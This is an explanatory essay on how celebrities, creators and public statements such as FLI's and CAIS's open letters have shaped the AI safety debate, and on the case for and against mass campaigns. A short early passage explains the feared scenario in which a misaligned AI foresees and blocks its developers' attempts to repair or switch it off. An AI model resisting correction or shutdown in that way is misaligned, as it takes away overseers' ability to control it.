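# Celebrities in the AI safety debate: what large audiences do for technical ideas, and to them

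## Public figures who have spoken about AI risk

AI safety is research and advocacy aimed at preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence, including the loss of human control over AI systems. For years the people who argued about it in public were mostly researchers and philosophers. Since 2014 people known for other work have joined them, first a physicist and two technology billionaires, and later actors, musicians, a prince and the hosts of political talk shows. Most joined by signing a public statement. Two American nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), organised the statements that drew the best-known names. The texts and signature lists are a good record of who has publicly supported the cause and which version of it they endorsed.

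### What the specialists fear

Specialists in AI research, AI safety and AI policy disagree about a great deal, but the central worry has a fairly standard form. Several companies aim to build superintelligence, which is AI that far outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Developers train modern AI systems on examples and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and they can test them only in situations that somebody thought of. So a system can emerge from training with aims that differ from the ones its developers intended, which specialists call misalignment. Engineers can repair this in a weak system. But if a system plans better than its operators do, it might predict the repair and prevent it, because it would achieve none of its present aims once switched off or rewritten. If that happened with a capable enough system, people could lose control for good.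 Specialists call this an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

Almost every sentence of that argument contains a condition, and people drop the conditions when they repeat it. Future of Life Institute staff kept them in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), where they wrote that they assume human-level AI is possible and nearer than many expected, allowed that they might be wrong, and claimed only that the consequences are profound if they are right. A headline has no room for the admission that they might be wrong. Familiar words such as "aims" and "intelligence" add to the misunderstanding, because listeners interpret them based on what they know of people.

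Experts also dispute the argument itself. Hendrix (2023) reported in *AI Researchers, Executives Call for Pause on Training New Systems* that Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, both regard talk of machines replacing humanity as hype. Narayanan added that it gets in the way of tackling harms that AI already does. The position furthest from that of the safety advocates is effective accelerationism, or e/acc, an online movement begun by technologists who want AI development to go faster and oppose most restrictions on it. An honest short version of the case would have to include the conditions, the unfamiliar ideas and the fact that experts disagree, and it is hard to see how anyone could fit all of that into thirty seconds.

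### Three kinds of messenger

Geoffrey Hinton warns about a technology he helped to build. He won the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics and shared the Turing Award, the top prize in computer science, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Bengio broadly agrees with his warnings, but LeCun does not. A listener who can't check the argument has some reason to defer to a scientist like Hinton, though less than his prizes suggest, because the prizewinners disagree.

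A public figure is someone widely known for work outside AI research, such as Prince Harry or the musician will.i.am. By signing a statement about AI risk, will.i.am can bring the subject to people who would never read a computer scientist, and show them that they don't need to be one to have a view. But his worry about human extinction isn't a reason for anyone to revise their estimate of how likely it is.

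A creator makes online video or audio for their own audience. Most creators have no more technical standing than an actor, but while an actor contributes a name and two sentences of comment, a creator can spend forty minutes on a subject and return to it the next week with the same viewers. AI safety groups have noticed this, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April on videos that such groups had backed.

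Real people don't fit these descriptions exactly. Stephen Hawking was a very famous scientist, but he did not work on AI. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the 2025 statement, is married to Tasha McCauley, a former member of OpenAI's board, so he is less of an outsider than he may seem.

### The warnings of 2014 and 2015

One of the earliest warnings to make headlines came from Stephen Hawking in December 2014, when a BBC interviewer asked him about the new software he used to speak, which contained a simple form of AI. Hawking replied that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He argued, as reported in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that such a machine would redesign itself faster and faster, and that humans, who evolve slowly, could not compete. This is one part of the specialists' argument, but it leaves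 out misalignment, so it does not explain why a machine that surpassed people would harm them. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, who built the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time", and mentioned that Elon Musk had called AI "our biggest existential threat".

Musk was milder a few weeks later. In a question-and-answer session on Reddit in January 2015, he said that the danger was not immediate and asked for much more work on AI safety, according to TheBlaze's *Billionaire Elon Musk warned that humanity should be concerned about this* (2015). Bill Gates agreed with him in his own Reddit session. Gates expected machines first to take over many jobs, which should be good if people managed it well, and a few decades later to become intelligent enough to worry about. Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent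 AI* (2015) also quotes an interview from the week before, in which Gates said he did not want to "stop things or slow things down".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) held a conference in Puerto Rico on 2–4 January 2015, which Musk attended, and then issued an open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding the pitfalls. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the first signers, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Hawking and Musk also signed, as advisers to the Cambridge centre. Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The list eventually reached 11,251 names on the page of FLI's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*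 (2015). The letter was easy to sign because it required nothing of the companies and the specialists on the list far outnumbered the celebrities.

### The pause letter, March 2023

On 14 March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful models for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. All work except the largest training runs could continue.

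FLI's staff wrote the text in consultation with Bengio, with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a standard AI textbook, and with the heads of several nonprofits. Everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. Those who then signed included Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the politician Andrew Yang and the historian Yuval Noah Harari.

Xi Jinping's name also appeared on the letter, but the signature was fake. FLI collected names through a web form, and pranksters added false ones after somebody shared the letter on social media before the organisers were ready. Readers of LessWrong, the forum where a network known as the rationalist community first worked out many AI safety ideas, spotted several of the fakes in the comments on *FLI open letter*. One noted that Xi's entry appeared to misspell "China". FLI also had to remove the names of Gates, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman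 and LeCun. Hendrix found an entry for John Wick, a film assassin, with his occupation given as massage therapist. According to Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop ‘Dangerous’ AI Race Is a Huge Mess*, FLI stopped displaying new signatures while it checked them, and told reporters that it had verified the notable signatories by contacting them directly. The list now has 31,810 signatures.

The fake signatures were embarrassing, but FLI could delete them. A deeper problem was that some of the genuine signatories had reservations. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI company Stability AI, signed and then wrote that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and frequent critic of the AI industry, thought the letter was imperfect but right in spirit. FLI replied that signatories need not agree with all of it, which is reasonable, but it means that the 31,810 signatures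 can't be counted as 31,810 votes for a pause. Four experts whose research FLI had cited objected to how it used their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. Bender, a co-author of the first paper in the letter's footnotes, told her followers that the dangers she had described were about concentrated power, discrimination and a polluted supply of information, never about AI being too powerful. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had advised the White House, liked the idea of a pause but wanted one that came with a plan and covered systems already in use.

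No major AI company paused in response to the letter. Musk, its most prominent signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time to compete with the ones he wanted to stop, as Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* noted two years later. His new company made it easy to dismiss the letter as a competitor's trick.

### One sentence, May 2023

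On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS kept the statement short because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and it wanted to make this easier, according to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The organisers wrote in a forum post, *Statement on AI Extinction*, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that a society treats as respectable.

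The statement proposes no policy, which explains much of the list of signatories. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, and all three led companies building the technology. Nobody from OpenAI had signed the pause letter. Hinton and Bengio headed the list of scientists, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), and no leader from Meta signed. CAIS confirmed each signatory by email or personal contact, a precaution that FLI had adopted in full only after the damage was done. Celebrities had little prominence. The press noticed the musician Grimes among the signatories, but CAIS left her out of its selection of notable names. Uproxx's *AI Enthusiast Grimes Acknowledges That Artificial Intelligance Poses A ‘Risk Of Extinction’* pointed out that she was promoting AI-made music at the time.

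### The Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025

FLI's next big effort, a 30-word statement, involved celebrities from the start. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), published on launch day, 22 October, named the prince before Hinton, a Nobel laureate, in its headline. The statement's signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that it "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it.

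FLI sought a broad range of signatories. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, will.i.am, the actors Stephen Fry and Gordon-Levitt, evangelical leaders, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser. Castanet explained that FLI included Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to reach Trump's supporters while his White House was loosening limits on AI. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that the argument had previously been "the nerds versus the nerds". He said the statement was meant to stigmatise the race to superintelligence until the US government stepped in. He had also written to the chief executives of the major American developers, but did not expect them to sign.

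The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) *Statement on Superintelligence* is only thirty words long, and its varied signatories have plenty of room to interpret it differently. Even the definition of superintelligence varies. The statement's preamble refers to AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. FLI's press release for the launch, which its website now carries under a later date as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most cognitive tasks", a considerably lower bar. The signatories' comments in the release differ even more. Russell insisted that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelical leaders, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary, which sounds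 like support for an ordinary ban. Fry wrote that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control, but specialists argue for this as a conclusion, with conditions attached, and it is not part of the definition. Gordon-Levitt complained mostly about chatbots that groom children and about endless advertising.

The signatures can still be sincere. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, a commentary on LessWrong, defends the statement's vagueness. It argues that the statement is meant to show publicly that many people oppose any act with a substantial chance of creating superintelligence under anything like present conditions, and that this can come before any particular policy.

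More than 2,000 people had signed the statement at its launch, according to The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*. One saved copy of the statement's page shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and FLI's website has since listed 134,015. Most of those signatories are ordinary members of the public, so the total doesn't measure support among prominent people like the few dozen whom journalists wrote about.

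### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026

For its next document, a declaration, FLI convened the coalition before the text was finished. About 90 people, among them church leaders, union representatives, progressive organisers and Trump-aligned commentators, met at a New Orleans hotel in January 2026 without knowing who else would be there. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a Verge report republished by the Institute for Family Studies, one of the declaration's endorsers, describes the meeting. The coalition drafted the declaration over several workshops, and FLI released it on 4 March, according to Hardin (2026) in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

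It has 33 principles under five headings. The signatories want off-switches on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content that could pass for human work, no legal personhood for AI, and criminal penalties for executives in the worst cases. Seven of the principles concern human control. One of those repeats the 2025 prohibition, except that scientists must now agree that superintelligence "can" be developed safely, rather than that it "will" be. This condition is weaker because something that can be developed safely may still be developed unsafely.

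The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also collected names differently for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), through a site that invites organisations and "prominent individuals" to endorse it and asks for an institutional email address as a check. The site lists 908 people and 313 organisations, with Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, at the top. FLI named no actors or musicians at the launch, but SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, endorsed the declaration as an organisation. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its 33 principles, and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a trade union body, attached a statement with eight labour demands of its own. A reader could support most of the principles without believing that superintelligence is possible, and The Philadelphia Inquirer observed that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its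 most extreme fears.

Between 2015 and 2026, the request changed from "study this" to "prohibit this", although the request in the one-sentence statement of May 2023 was weaker than the one in that March's letter. Executives signed when the text committed them to nothing, and mostly stayed away when it would have stopped their work. Suleyman, who also signed in 2015, is an exception. As executives dropped out, people with audiences joined, which makes sense if the plan has changed from persuading the companies to getting governments to overrule them.

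### The disagreement about whether it helps

People who worry about AI risk disagree about whether celebrity attention is worth its drawbacks. Some argue that governments will not restrain a rich industry until voters insist, and that voters will not insist on something they have barely heard of, so the case has to reach the largest audiences available. Others reply that the argument loses its qualifications when celebrities repeat it and becomes tied to whatever they do next, and that a small field has limited credibility to risk. A third group would work through trained online creators, hoping to give a large audience a decent explanation.

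Much of the dispute is about how far reach competes with fidelity. Reach is how many people receive a message and how long they attend to it. Fidelity is how much of an idea's content, including its conditions and doubts, survives when someone passes it on. The camps also disagree about matters of fact: whether a famous messenger changes anyone's mind, what audiences understand afterwards, whether musicians and other outsiders have told the specialists anything worth hearing, and whether attention affects politics. The last question depends on salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with other issues, not which side they take. A voter can tell a pollster that superintelligence should be delayed and still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

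## The case for taking AI risk to the largest audiences

Most of the people who argue for a mass audience came to AI safety from other fields. John Sherman spent decades in television and video production. He took up the subject after reading a 2023 *Time* article by Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expected a too-powerful AI to kill everyone on Earth. Sherman is now president of the AI Risk Network, and his podcast on extinction risk gained over 150,000 YouTube subscribers in eighteen months. Alex McCoy is a progressive organiser who led the left wing of Humans First, a political advocacy group. Akshyae Singh co-founded The Frame, which trains online creators to talk about AI safety. The exception is Devin Kim, an early employee of Elon Musk's company xAI, where he led work on the tools for training its Grok models. He became president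 of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in June 2026 (Center for AI Safety, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President*, 2026).

Advocates argue that legislators act on what voters care about, and that voters have heard little about losing control of AI because specialists kept the argument to themselves while lobbyists and populists talked to the public. They say that specialists also explain the risk badly and that many people distrust them, so someone else has to make the case, preferably a celebrity with fans in both parties. Evidence can count against these claims. Advocates also make a democratic argument, that people whose lives AI will change are entitled to hear about it, which would hold even if celebrities changed no one's mind.

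### What legislators respond to

McCoy expects Congress to legislate on AI, and expects the organised groups that take part to shape the result. He made this argument in *The AI safety movement needs normies* (slang for ordinary people), published in Transformer in April 2026. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. AI safety groups can't match that, so McCoy wants them to ally with groups that have power of their own. But Brendan Steinhauser, who helped build the conservative Tea Party movement, told Shapira in *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that the money probably won't move public opinion much, because Americans don't trust the companies spending it.

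A large counterexample is President Trump's order against state AI rules. Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters*, pointed out that Trump issued it even though Congress had defeated a moratorium on state AI regulation almost unanimously and most voters opposed one. A president can also veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thought those votes would be pretty hard to get at the level of public concern that followed the November 2026 midterm elections.

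Legislators do respond when voters care about something near their homes. *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter issue on those elections, notes how quickly politicians changed their positions on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on. But the newsletter's staff could not tell how far fear of AI itself had affected the vote. They also doubted that blocking data centres would prevent a catastrophe, since companies can build them elsewhere and improve their models without more computing power.

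Legislators mostly act on what voters care about, which is a problem for anyone whose main concern is extinction. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic that Transformer cites. Sherman answers that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". Transformer illustrates this with an imaginary family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about new AI policies at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, the parents don't know what their teenager is doing on ChatGPT, and the eldest wants to leave college and work in construction. Sherman would start with these worries and get to extinction later.

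McCoy goes further and attributes such worries to a single cause, which is that billionaire investors and executives answer to nobody. That explains only part of what the specialists fear. A publicly owned laboratory that answered to an elected parliament could still train a system with the wrong aims and lose control of it. A coalition might win everything it wanted on jobs, children and electricity bills without reducing that risk.

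The argument also assumes that people start to worry once somebody explains the danger. Noah Wilson, who holds that public concern drives government action and "not the other way around", tested this on 100 people in the United States, including 20 friends and family members who volunteered. Each spent about three minutes reading one of four short texts, and 79% then said that they were more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson had no comparison group and asked people to judge the change in themselves straight after they had read a warning, so some may have given the answer he seemed to want. He also offers an effect size (Cohen's *f* = 0.228) as evidence that the reading affected people, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed in their effects, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance (*p* = 0.179).

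### Years of talking among insiders

Sherman said "For too long this conversation has been hidden from the public" in Center for AI Safety's *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, which announced a job he held only briefly in 2025. "Hidden" is too strong, since Hawking's warning and FLI's first open letter were both public by early 2015, but specialists did little to organise the people who read about them. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the conversation broke through to the mainstream public and policymakers in the autumn of 2026, after years of discussion in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI circles. According to Singh, "Who are you guys?" is the usual response to the field outside those circles and Washington.

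The specialists were reticent because they feared that publicity would start a race to build the thing they were warning about, and they were partly right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* took existential risk from obscure blogs to the bestseller lists in 2014, and Transformer counts it among the motives for founding OpenAI. The best reply from those who want a still larger audience is probably that the race is already under way, so publicity can no longer start it.

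Some specialists now consider the field's insularity a mistake. McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts for *Big Picture AI Safety* between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked what the field had got wrong. Eight said it was too insular. Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because the rationalist community wanted to work only with people who shared its views.

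Most of the complaints about insularity had little to do with the general public, though. Two of the eight thought that the field had been too quick to dismiss AI ethicists, who study harms such as racism and concentrated power. Two wanted more contact with universities, two thought that computer scientists undervalued other disciplines, and two objected to jargon such as "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Only three of the 17 interviewees said that the field had underestimated what public support and policy could do. Six wanted better communication with the wider world, but four thought that some voices were already too extreme or too weird. McLean warns that his sample may not be representative, that it includes nobody from MIRI, and that an expert who didn't raise a theme may still agree with it. The interviews are decent evidence that the field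 was inward-looking, but much weaker evidence that its experts wanted a mass movement.

The claim that others filled the gap is harder to test. Transformer lists industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals. The lobbyists would probably have come anyway, given how much money is at stake. Senator Bernie Sanders, one of the politicians, met Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, at their offices in February 2026, so at least one populist has heard the specialists' case directly. The example of radicalisation fits the theory worst, because the suspect had already heard about AI risk. Police arrested a 20-year-old man after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026. The man had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which condemned the attack.

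### Who should do the talking

Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people", each talking to their own community, instead of "strangers from a foreign land speaking a different language". Singh says the danger isn't hard to grasp and that he can explain it to his parents. He thinks specialists make it unintelligible because they treat explaining as an inconvenience. Aella, a writer who helped set up a training camp for creators in 2026, had watched "nerds" try to communicate and concluded that "they don't know how to talk or get the concepts across", according to Transformer's *Plz Don’t Kill Us*.

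These are impressions, but the field's makeup gives them some support. The Seismic poll found women more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in AI safety, particularly in technical jobs. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew a couple of hundred people at most, mainly men and nearly all white. One sign read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", which makes sense only to people who know that GPUs are chips used to train AI.

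Distrust of the field is a separate problem from poor explanation, and a better or more popular speaker may not solve it. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher whom McLean interviewed, thought the field spent too much effort on gaining money and influence, and that outsiders could not easily tell its stated motives from a pursuit of power. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, compared the field's part in founding the leading AI companies to people worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies. Ngo's remedy was for specialists to be open and competent and to explain the risks in terms the public could follow.

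The biggest burst of attention in 2026 also followed a warning from a specialist. On 9 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic because AI could cause human extinction. His post had more than 170 million views within days, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Coxon thought the cyberattacks of the previous months had made people ready to listen. Chief executives then kept the story in the news by calling for a slowdown. His post shows that a specialist can reach an enormous audience without a celebrity's help, perhaps most easily by giving up a job, but it doesn't prove that specialists make good messengers in ordinary times.

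Sherman's regular people are also not celebrities. A neighbour who speaks at a town meeting has people's trust without being famous. Prince Harry is famous but has no particular standing on AI risk, so somebody could accept everything Sherman says about specialists and still see no reason to involve him.

### Famous names from both parties

Campaigns usually recruit famous people to reach those who don't read policy news. On 3 October 2026, more than 60 well-known creators launched Team Human, a CAIS-supported campaign for an international slowdown in AI development. CAIS says the coalition has a combined total of over 300 million subscribers. Many of these subscribers presumably never read about AI policy, but the total counts a person once for every channel they follow and doesn't show how many watched.

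The Future of Life Institute (FLI) makes a different claim, that the range of people who signed its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence is a sign that Republicans and Democrats alike worry about AI and want rules for it. After the launch, its staff asked newsletter readers who would have predicted that Steve Bannon and Susan Rice would sign the same letter. Hardin, writing for FLI, called the signatories an "unprecedented and politically diverse coalition". CAIS, which has organised a statement of its own, described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

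FLI is probably right that support crosses party lines, but the list is weak evidence of that, because FLI sought out a mixed group. Polls are better evidence. According to Wiblin, four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development. The list might still reassure conservative and liberal listeners that AI safety isn't the other side's cause.

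Signing the same document is also much easier than working together, as Humans First discovered. CAIS incubated the group and gave it an initial loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. It launched in March 2026 as a nonpartisan organisation, with McCoy in charge of the left and Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran, in charge of the right. "In theory, it was a great idea," Kremer later said in Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*. But she said "it just wasn't going to work", because the two sides operate differently and don't share a vocabulary. By August the group described itself as a grassroots conservative organisation with Kremer as its chair. Conservative outlets still disavowed it, and Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) reported accusations that it was a fake grassroots group aligned with the left.

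The failure suggests that a list with Bannon and Rice on it is weak evidence that their followers could campaign for the same law. None of this refutes McCoy, who never promised that his allies would be comfortable. Spitfire News reported that he told a Humans First town hall he had made "weird bedfellows" in this fight.

### Songs and a retreat

CAIS has also turned to musicians, on the theory that art conveys something a research paper cannot. On 17 September 2026 it announced the Soundtrack of Safety, a songwriting contest run with HiiiWAV, an Oakland incubator for creative technology. The contest offered $25,000 in prizes for songs about living with AI, on subjects such as falling in love with a chatbot or seeing a machine learn one's trade. The judges were the rapper P-Lo, the producer Zeke Finn, Maya Carter and AI safety experts from CAIS. The finalists' songs were played live with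 the Soul Slappers, the rapper E-40's band, on 3 October at the close of Oakland Tech Week.

Sasha Allen of Los Angeles won $15,000 for "The Bluebirds", a folk song about what humanity loses, creatively and environmentally, when machines take over making art. Meaghan Maples and Ian Kelly won $6,000 for second place with "Skin", in which people hand more and more of their lives to AI until they risk losing their very selves. Maya Love Coppola's "ADAI (After Artificial Intelligence)" came third and won $3,000. It is the only one of the three that CAIS describes as being about building something people can no longer control.

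Bosko Kante, HiiiWAV's co-founder, defended the idea in the Center for AI Safety's press release of 8 October. He said that a policy paper can describe what AI might do, whereas a song "makes you feel it", and that a room full of people who had never read a safety report "understood exactly what's at stake". The claim about songs is plausible. Kante, who helped to run the event, offers only his own impression of the room as evidence that people understood. Whether they did also depends on what he thinks is at stake. A listener could be moved by "The Bluebirds" and leave with a strong view about artists' livelihoods and none about misalignment.

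An 81-year-old resident at Oakland Tech Week wanted help removing Google's Gemini assistant from her devices because it kept talking to her uninvited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *At the epicenter of AI, San Francisco Bay residents take on the technology* (2026). Songs about growing dependence on AI probably suit people with such worries better than songs about superintelligence. Sherman would call this a distraction. In *A song for a better future with AI*, an entrant in an earlier creative contest made a more modest claim than Kante's: a song "may not be ideal to explain a complex topic", but it adds emotion and entertainment to a subject that is usually dry. On that view, a song gets people interested in the subject, but someone else has to explain it.

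From 6 to 8 October, CAIS and a group called With Good Neighbors held the RenAIssance Retreat in Los Angeles for actors, creators, philanthropists and media executives to discuss "cultural interventions" for AI. Shaina Zafar, who founded With Good Neighbors, described the guests as "cultural tastemakers" who were already committing money. CAIS announced no guest list and no projects, so it's too early to say what came of the retreat. It was also invitation-only, so it did not itself open up a field that tends to talk behind closed doors, although the guests have audiences of their own.

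### What people are owed

The democratic argument is that if companies are taking a risk with everybody's lives, they owe everybody an account of it, even if the account changes no votes. Kim says that AI development has "not been subject to any meaningful democratic input or public accountability". Dan Hendrycks, who runs CAIS with him, says that the public deserves to know what is going on with superintelligence and to "have a say in the matter". Singh, who grew up in India, applies the point beyond America, asking how people who have never heard from him could know what would benefit him.

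Kim's version slightly overstates the facts. New York's elected legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, which requires major AI developers to disclose their safety protocols and report serious misuse. Alex Bores, the assemblyman behind it, still says the question facing voters is whether Americans "get a say in the development of AI at all". One state law gives the public some say, but not much for a technology that affects everyone.

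Some appeals to democracy are about results rather than rights. In *HAI Fellow Colin Garvey*, a 2020 Stanford HAI interview, Garvey defended popular control of AI because he thought democratic decision-making produces more intelligent outcomes. McCoy wants to put the people most affected at the centre of the movement because they "are going to fight the hardest". Both predictions could turn out to be wrong, but the claim that people are entitled to know does not depend on them.

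The argument from the public's right to a say is also narrower than its supporters tend to assume. It justifies telling the public, but it supports using an actor rather than a schoolteacher or a public hearing only if the actor reaches more people. It requires an accurate account, because telling a frightened audience only the worst case doesn't meet the obligation. People would need to hear the conditions in the specialists' argument, and that scientists such as Yann LeCun reject it. They might then decide that they want the technology anyway, and anyone who argues from their right to a say would have to accept that decision.

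## The case for restraint

Many objections to mass campaigns start from the difficulty of explaining AI risk accurately to a very large audience, but the objectors agree about little else. Some think advanced AI might well cause a catastrophe and fear that famous advocates will make it harder to prevent. Others think the danger is speculative, or less urgent than the harms AI already does, so they see a celebrity who repeats the warning as spreading an error. Proof that celebrities are persuasive would alarm this second group, though it might reassure the first.

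### A movement its founders can't steer

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the policy researcher Anton Leicht argues that a popular movement would put two of the field's assets at risk. AI safety experts have credibility with policymakers, and the public already supports regulating AI, if only vaguely.

Leicht's first reason is that nobody yet knows which policies would make advanced AI safe, and the answer changes with the technology. It depends, for instance, on how competitive Chinese models are and how developers divide computing power between training a model and running it. Leicht says a movement formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training, would now have an unworkable demand. It is much harder for a mass movement than for a small group of specialists to drop a proposal when the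 facts change, because the movement's members joined for a particular demand and may treat a new one as a betrayal. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united people with very different motives behind a single policy, and Leicht notes that nobody managed to move them on to another issue afterwards. Meanwhile, the measures that AI safety groups have mostly pursued, such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections, are too modest to inspire a crowd.

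Supporters of such a movement would also struggle to tell whether they were winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to speed limits while keeping the same goal. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. An apparent victory might even make things worse, for example if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally.

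Leicht expects most of the movement's members to join over easier causes such as fear for jobs, environmental complaints and dislike of big companies. These causes would gradually set the agenda, especially as politicians prepare for a populist presidential election in 2028. Legislators could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with laws that do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

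The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published a month later, avoids part of this problem. It names an outcome instead of a quantity of computing power, so a new training method doesn't make it obsolete. But it does this by leaving out nearly everything a legislator would need to draft a law. FLI's March 2026 declaration, in which the ban on superintelligence is one of 33 principles, looks more like the drift Leicht predicted.

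The people who might join such a coalition have little in common. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* mentions Hollywood writers striking over AI clauses, towns protesting against data centres, and researchers writing reports on the singularity, a hypothetical point after which AI improves too fast for people to follow. A forum post, *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, replies that they could unite against concentrated power even if their reasons differ, and suggests that campaigners go to union meetings and churches to find out. Transformer adds that extinction may need a coalition to get on the agenda, because it ranks lowest among the public's worries about AI. That is a reasonable answer to the worry about drift, but it doesn't protect the experts' credibility.

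Leicht's argument about public support is more original. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. He credits popular opposition that Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn had channelled, and thinks it worked because senators believed it was genuine. An anti-AI group with 5,000 votes matters to a politician mainly as possible evidence of a much larger public mood, and it is poor evidence if a foundation paid to organise it. Humans First, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) incubated in 2026, faced accusations of this kind within months of its launch.

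But Bannon, Leicht's best example of authentic public pressure, is one of the best-known political broadcasters in the United States, which suggests that fame does not itself ruin a campaign's credibility. On Leicht's account, Bannon helped because AI safety groups had not prompted him. FLI has since collected his signature, which may have made him slightly less useful in the next fight.

The experts could also suffer for what other people do in their name. Most people don't know the field well, so they will judge it by whatever is most visible. Leicht grants that vocal activists can help moderates, as many studies of environmental protest suggest, but only if the public can tell the two apart. Telling them apart is difficult when the same donors fund both. He recalls that AI safety suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur and donor whose exchange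 collapsed in 2022.

Celebrities make this kind of damage harder to avoid. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, another forum post, distinguishes the politics that a safety campaign needs, such as licensing and treaties, from "hobby politics", such as its members' opinions on immigration or the Middle East. Each of those opinions makes the campaign somewhat less credible to people who disagree. A specialist can keep such opinions private, but the public already knows what Bannon thinks about immigration. FLI recruited from both sides, presumably hoping that the associations would cancel out, but it's just as possible that every listener will dislike somebody on the list.

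Leicht would support narrow groups that speak for a particular constituency rather than one broad movement. He praises Encode, a youth organisation that has made progress with legislation against child sexual abuse material, and suggests similar groups for workers and for artists concerned about copyright. Famous people would still have plenty to do. A singer who objects to a company copying her voice is talking about her own trade, so her qualifications are clear. But she would not be talking about extinction, so any help she gave on that subject would be indirect.

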